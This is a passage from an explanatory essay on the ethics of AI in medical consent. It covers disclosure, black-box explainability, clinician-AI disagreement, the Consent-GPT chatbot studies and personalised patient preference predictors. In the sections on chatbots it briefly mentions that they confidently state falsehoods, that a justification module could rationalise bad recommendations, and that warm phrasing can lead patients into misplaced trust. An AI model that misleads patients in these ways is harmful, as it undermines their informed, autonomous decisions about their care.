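Hatherley's other objection is that mandatory disclosure might harm patients by helping others avoid accountability for misusing these systems. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) raise a similar worry in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does in surgery, so hospitals may be tempted to use it to excuse too much. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that consent may be appropriate when there is a choice about whether to use an AI tool, but they deny that respect for autonomy can replace rigorous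 standards.

Graham cannot test the software himself. Telling him about it and having him sign a form does not make it safer, but the hospital can then point to his consent. This is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a safety measure. It is a weaker reason not to disclose, since a hospital can tell patients what software it uses and remain fully responsible for whether it works.

*From bedside to bench*, a recent paper on predictive AI, warns that when a records system generates risk scores automatically and nobody discusses them, patients may have little influence over how the scores shape their care. It recommends finding out early whether, when and how patients want to hear about their risks. For psychosis, Zhang and colleagues similarly advise clinicians to get consent before the interview, so that patients know they are at some risk and that more precise information is available.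 Patients need to know this to make an informed choice not to hear more. A hospital could likewise ask patients whether they want to hear about their risks before it runs a predictive model.

### Does the patient need an explanation?

Telling Graham that the doctor used a program would not explain why it recommended surgery. If the program is a black-box model, the doctor may not know either.

Many writers think that the opacity of AI recommendations need not affect consent. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which collects arguments from both sides, quotes the view that "informed consent has never required a mechanistic understanding of an intervention". On this view, patients have to know about risks and benefits, and it would be a double standard to demand more of AI. For example, the leaflet in a box of pills lists the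 side effects, and few people would refuse the pills because nobody had explained the chemistry.

Pugh's account supports this argument up to a point, because technical detail rarely helps a patient connect her options with her values. But unlike a pill, whose effects on his body Graham needs to know, a recommendation is a claim about what he ought to do, so he can reasonably ask what supports it. *Machine learning in medicine* makes the related argument that the methods used to appraise drugs do not fully address models that begin to make high-risk decisions in place of clinicians.

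Good average results can also conceal a serious mistake about one group. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Doctors could spot the error because they could read the model's rules, but they might have missed it in a black-box model.

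Other writers hold that doctors owe patients reasons as a matter of respect. Someone who receives an upsetting diagnosis may find it easier to accept, and feel less like an object, if the doctor can explain how she reached it. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, consider a black-box model with a second component that offers a justification for its output. This would give Graham and his doctor something to discuss, but a program that can produce a plausible justification for a good recommendation may be able to produce one for a bad recommendation too.

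Pugh's view that reasons come from the object of a desire suggests that Graham's reasons for having surgery would come from facts about the surgery, his tumour and his life, not about the program. If his doctor can truthfully say that his tumour is of a kind that tends to spread, he has a reason to consider surgery even if the program reached its recommendation some other way. On this reading, patients need reasons for the treatment, which a doctor can often supply, but can usually do without an explanation of the model.

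Sometimes the only reason anyone can give for believing a model's recommendation is that the model has been right before. Graham would then need to know how reliable the model is, and for which patients. People seem to want this information anyway. In interviews about trusting such models, doctors and patients cared mainly about accuracy and whether the training data were sound and relevant, and less about how the algorithm worked.

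Bioethicists disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify a doctor's reliance on an opaque model. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, examines the view that clinicians must have access to an explanation of the model's output. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* treats explainability as one of several considerations, which does not automatically override the others. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, offer a practical procedure for introducing black-box systems, which presupposes that hospitals may sometimes use them. Wilkinson and Savulescu are Pugh's colleagues and frequent co-authors, but he did not work on this paper.

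A reliable figure is of little use to a patient who misunderstands it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which 64 per cent of participants did not realise that taking part carried extra risks. For psychosis, they suggest reducing seventeen possible courses of the condition to three: over a year, about 43 per cent of patients recover, 41 per cent continue to have mild symptoms and 16 per cent develop psychosis. They add that clinicians need proper training before they give anyone this news. In one study, clinicians without special training judged patients to be at risk, but only 53 per cent of those patients met the criteria. A doctor who passes on a program's score without knowing what it means is similarly unprepared.

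### When the doctor and the software disagree

Suppose Graham's doctor would have advised surveillance, but the program recommends surgery. The doctor might defer to the program, overrule it or ask for a second opinion. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss such conflicts in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without judging the reasons for it oneself. It makes sense if the program is right more often than the doctor, but it also means adopting the program's mistakes. Doctors who are supposed to be checking a program may defer to it instead. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestions were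 right, but only 20 per cent of the time when they were wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

Overruling the program keeps a person in charge, but a doctor who overrules it whenever she disagrees gains nothing from the program, because she ignores it when it could have corrected her. She may also worry about being sued. Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted a program's advice to give standard care than if she had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that if AI proves more accurate than doctors, doctors may become obliged to rely on it, which would make overruling it harder still.

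One proposed compromise is to treat the program's recommendation as a second opinion and ask another doctor for a third if it conflicts with the first doctor's. The third opinion takes time, and the new doctor may share the first doctor's training and blind spots. If two doctors can always overrule the program, they will also overrule it when it has detected something that doctors tend to miss.

All of these responses rest on the assumption that the doctor's judgement and the program's recommendation conflict over a fact. In Graham's case, both may be based on the same four percentages and differ only in the weight given to continence. Deferring to the program would then impose its weighting on Graham, overruling it would impose the doctor's, and consulting another doctor would only add a third. The sensible course is to ask Graham how much continence matters to him.

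Graham might reply that he will do whatever the program suggests. On Pugh's account this could be an autonomous decision, because the program's good record of predicting survival and incontinence gives him an apparent reason to believe its predictions. But that record is not evidence of how much he should mind being incontinent. He can leave that judgement to the program too, but someone has to tell him first that the program is making it.

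## Language models in consent and the prediction of patients' wishes from 2023 to 2026

Graham had a doctor who could talk him through the program's advice. Since 2023, bioethicists have discussed handing more of that conversation to large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A chatbot could explain an operation and answer the patient's questions before she signs the consent form. A model trained on a patient's own writings could estimate what she would want when she can no longer say. Several of Pugh's Oxford colleagues helped to develop these proposals, but he did not co-write the main papers, so his views on them can only be inferred.

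### A chatbot before surgery

Surgeons often leave it to a junior doctor to explain an operation and get the patient's signature. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2024) consider giving much of this job to a chatbot. They point out that the people who do it now often lack the time and clinical knowledge to do it well, and conclude that in some situations a chatbot's benefits could far outweigh those of current practice.

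Current consent discussions set a fairly low standard for a chatbot to meet. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49 per cent finished the discussion in ten minutes or less. Patients often have this discussion on the morning of the operation. With a chatbot, a patient could ask questions at home for a fortnight, in her own language, without worrying that she was wasting a doctor's time. But chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so a doctor would still have to check what the patient had learned. The surgeon would also remain responsible for judging whether she had the capacity to decide and was choosing freely.

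Early trials suggest that chatbots can improve understanding. A systematic review, *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, describes a randomised trial with patients due to have a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Some had the usual talk with a doctor, and others put their questions to GPT-3. The groups were about equally satisfied, but the chatbot group understood the risks significantly better. In a simulated consultation with GPT-4, 71 per cent of participants felt sufficiently informed to decide, but only 57 per cent felt respected and would recommend the process.

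The angiogram result counts in the chatbot's favour on Pugh's account. But he requires more than understanding, since a patient can list the risks of a procedure without having thought about which ones matter to her.

### Would the public accept it?

Allen and colleagues tested whether people would regard consent obtained this way as valid. In November 2024 they gave 376 British adults a story about Robin, who needs keyhole surgery to remove a diseased gallbladder. GPT-4 wrote a conversation about the operation that was the same in every version of the story, but was attributed to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app called Consent-GPT. In every version the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, whether Robin could justifiably sue the hospital over a complication.

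| Who explained the operation | Agreed the consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Suing justified if Robin was warned (median) | Suing justified if Robin was not warned (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 98% | 97% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96% | 93% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 88% | 60% | 20 | 81 |

Most participants accepted consent given through the app as valid, but many would not have liked the experience. One wrote that it "feels less meaningful than giving consent to a real person", though another thought the AI had probably explained things more clearly than a doctor would. The preference for people held even though the human versions gave Robin only ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while the app was available for two weeks. The median age was 32 and nobody was over 60, so the survey provides little evidence about the older patients who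 have a lot of the surgery.

It also measures what people think valid consent is, which may differ from what an ethicist would require. Earlier research found that the public often cares more about whether a patient can decide autonomously than about whether she actually decides rationally and with good information. Pugh's test concerns the actual decision, so if Robin understood the operation equally well in all three versions, he would have no reason to think the decision less autonomous because an app explained it.

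### Help with thinking

A chatbot could also help patients work out what they want. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose a four-stage process. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals with her. The chatbot then informs her and helps her clarify her values. It writes a report of her questions and concerns, flagging any sign that she has misunderstood something or is under pressure. Finally, the doctor uses the report to resolve any remaining issues and confirms her consent.

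The theory behind this comes from Wilkinson and Levy's *Scaffolding informed consent* (2024). They argue that other people not only help us decide well but also supply part of the content of our values. Someone may be sincerely committed to equality, for example, but have only a vague idea of what it requires and rely on people she trusts for the details. If that is right, a patient left to decide alone may be less able to express her own values. Wilkinson and Levy conclude that doctors have a duty to provide support, and should protect patients only from unwanted influence.

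Suppose Helen is deciding about a major operation and tells the chatbot that she wants to stay independent. The chatbot could ask whether she means living in her own home, managing her own money or washing without help, since an operation might protect one of these and endanger another. Pugh would probably welcome the question, because he thinks a doctor can make a patient's decision more autonomous by asking her to explain her priorities. But Helen's answer has to fit what else she cares about. If she adopts a definition of independence the chatbot offers just because it sounds sensible, she may end up pursuing something she has no reason of her own to want. Wilkinson and Levy similarly say that any commitment must develop naturally from a person's values as a whole.

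Pugh has led the development of a decision aid for museums. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), the tool gives trustees structured questions about whether to return a cultural artefact, so that they can work through the moral issues and record their reasoning. He therefore seems to have no general objection to software that prompts people to reason.

### Mistaking the chatbot for a person

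People who rely on others usually watch for signs of incompetence or ill will. Allen and colleagues think patients could develop the same habit with a chatbot, checking its answers against what they already know and what their doctor tells them.

Beatrice Marchegiani, a researcher at Oxford, argued in a 2025 article that chatbots undermine their users' autonomy because people who see them as human form false beliefs. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, warn that such beliefs can lead people to trust a system too much and tell it more than they should. The usual signs of trustworthiness may then mislead a patient. A nurse's warm manner is some evidence that she cares, but a chatbot can produce the same phrases whether or not its advice is good.

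Suppose Helen's chatbot tells her it understands why she is nervous. She concludes that it is looking out for her and would have mentioned anything serious, so she asks the surgeon no questions. She is mistaken about the chatbot, not the operation, so on Pugh's account her decision can still be autonomous if she already knows what she needs to know. The mistake does more damage if it keeps her from learning something essential, or if she agrees to surgery to avoid disappointing the chatbot, a motive unrelated to whether the operation is worth having.

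Marchegiani's objection applies more to some chatbots than to others. Giving a chatbot a plainer manner and having it regularly remind patients that it is a program should help, although patients may then be less willing to ask it questions they are too embarrassed to ask a doctor.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia cannot give consent, even with a chatbot's help. Doctors usually turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would use survey data to estimate what people with the patient's demographic characteristics tend to want. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate of this kind would ignore the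 patient's own reasons.

In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version, known as P4. Developers would further train a general language model on material about one person, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. Ideally she would choose the material while still competent. If she later lost capacity, her family and doctors could describe the situation to the model and ask what she would have wanted. They would treat its answer as one piece of evidence and make the decision themselves.

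Earp argues that respecting the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide means being guided by the values she held when she could. P4 is meant to draw on her own values rather than those of people who resemble her. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that the model should identify treatments that fit her deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. For instance, doctors should not withhold a drip merely because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it.

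This brings P4 close to Pugh's condition on motives, because a patient who considers her fear groundless does not endorse her desire to refuse. But someone has to decide which of her aversions are morbid and which express her values. An unconscious patient, unlike a competent one, cannot contradict a doctor who gets this wrong.

### Starke and Jox's objections

The bioethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised several objections in 2024. Language models can give contradictory answers, and rewording a question can change the answer. A personalised model might also give the most common opinion in its original training data when the patient held the opposite one. Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, an understanding that comes from knowing her and her life story.

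Earp and colleagues reply that relatives are also sensitive to wording, and that developers can adjust how much weight a model gives to personal data. They doubt that understanding is essential, because if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, that is worth knowing even if nobody knows why. A model could also cite evidence. In one of their examples, it finds a 1990 email in which John wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke, and said that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that.

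The email is the most persuasive part of this reply because John's family can read it and judge how seriously he meant it. But once they have read it, they hardly need a prediction. The program has helped mainly by finding one message among thousands, which a good search tool could also do. If John never wrote such a message, the prediction has to be based on less relevant material, and his family may be unable to tell whether it reflects John or the many strangers whose writing the model was first trained on.

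### How accurate are the predictions?

Starke and Jox have since helped to build a prototype, using somewhat different machine-learning methods. Earp and colleagues report that its mean accuracy was 70.6 per cent, at least as high as typical published estimates for relatives. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, obtained 70.5 per cent by giving GPT-4 samples of people's answers and asking it to predict other answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, and then levelled off.

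A tool that does as well as a relative would be valuable to patients who have no relatives. For other patients, an error rate of about three in ten is a reason to keep asking the family. Cheng also found that GPT-4 did better when the options differed more noticeably, so it may be least reliable in close cases, where families most need help.

Earp and colleagues hope for much better results because of a study in which AI models interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each. Language models then used the interviews to predict each person's answers to a long social survey. They scored about 85 per cent, but this score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, to take an invented figure, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the model matched 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, of the original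 answers. That would still be impressive, since nobody can expect a model to predict people's answers better than they can repeat them.

All these figures have a more basic problem. Researchers test predictors by comparing their output with what competent people say they would choose, but Earp and colleagues want P4 to depart from such choices when they result from fear or weakness of will. Correctly predicting a needle-phobic patient's refusal would therefore raise a model's score, even though P4 is meant to depart from that refusal.

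### Is it a twin?

Earp and colleagues describe P4 as akin to a "digital psychological twin" of the patient. Engineers use "digital twin" for a computer model of something like a turbine, which sensors keep up to date. Annoni and colleagues argue that the term is seriously misleading when people apply it to a language model of a person. They consider three things it might mean:

- The model's answers closely resemble the person's.
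- The model also has access to the facts and memories that shaped the person, and behaves as one consistent character in every part of life.
- The model also has conscious experiences like the person's.

They find that current systems meet none of the three requirements. For the first, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked both the same ten questions. Experts could often tell Dennett's answers from the model's. The experiment used GPT-3, and language models have improved enormously since, so this evidence is dated. The second requirement is more relevant to medicine. Annoni and colleagues imagine a model of Derek Parfit that generates the correct statement that he loved photography, but bases it only on what people like him often enjoy, not on his trips to photograph Venice. A model that predicts John's wishes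 from the habits of men his age has the same fault, however much of his email it is given.

P4 can be useful without being a twin, as long as it is informative about treatment. A family can learn something from its prediction without believing that the patient is speaking to them. Calling it a twin could still do harm. Annoni and colleagues fear that the name will encourage developers to imitate a patient's speech or even her appearance, and that relatives will then defer to the imitation even when they have information it lacks. Earp and colleagues say that families should be free not to consult P4, but an anonymous reviewer of their paper doubted that this would be enough, since relatives may feel obliged to use it once hospitals have it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose starting with small, controlled studies.

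### Whose decision is it?

Annoni's more fundamental objection to the case for P4, made in 2025, is that choosing as the patient would have chosen does not get its moral force from respect for her former autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that this departs from the standard view, which they have defended elsewhere.

Pugh's distinctions suggest that both sides are partly right. A patient has no decisional autonomy while she is unconscious, because she can't form a decision, and a program that picks the treatment she would have wanted does not enable her to choose it. But she may have had long-term aims that her family can still honour or go against. If she always wanted to avoid being kept alive for years without speech, an accurate prediction could help the end of her life go as she planned.

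The case for P4 is much stronger if John decided beforehand that his doctors should use it. They would then be carrying out his own decision, rather as the Dutch patient's doctors did when they continued his brain stimulation. For that decision to meet Pugh's condition of understanding, John would need to know that a program would guess his wishes from his records. If he thought a copy of his mind would decide for him, he would have misunderstood what he was choosing, much like Pugh's vasectomy patient. This is probably the best reason to avoid the word "twin" when asking patients for permission.

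Earp and colleagues take a further suggestion from the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style. P4 could draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would want if she lost capacity, and she could correct the draft while still competent. She might discover that the draft was wrong about her wishes, or that she had never thought about the question. Once she has considered and approved the document, it records her own decision. But she might sign it without reading it carefully, and doctors might later treat a prediction as her considered wish.

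### Pugh's insurance project

Pugh's own current work on prediction is a project on insurance, which runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2028. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Predictive Technologies, Ethics, and the Future of Insurance*, AI, digital health tools and genetic tests allow insurers to assess each customer's risks far more individually. Customers might get policies that suit them better, but personalised pricing also raises questions about fairness, privacy, autonomy and solidarity. The project concentrates on life, critical illness and income protection insurance. One strand covers privacy, consent and data, and the other covers fairness, discrimination and solidarity. Pugh plans workshops with people affected by the changes to help set the research agenda.

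The project has little public output so far. Its page lists only a 2021 article by Pugh on genetic information, insurance and justice, which appeared four years before the project began. The Uehiro Oxford Institute has since appointed two research fellows in the ethics of predictive technologies. One of them, Joost Mollen, previously worked on AI and healthcare policy at the Dutch health ministry.

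The research on consent could lead Pugh back to the fitness trackers he discussed in 2020. Suppose an insurer offers Owen a discount for sharing his step count. On Pugh's account of coercion, this is an ordinary offer as long as Owen can refuse and keep his current policy. But if most healthy customers accept, the insurer may regard anyone who refuses as a bad risk and raise the standard price. Owen would then have to pay more to keep his data private, even though nobody had threatened him.
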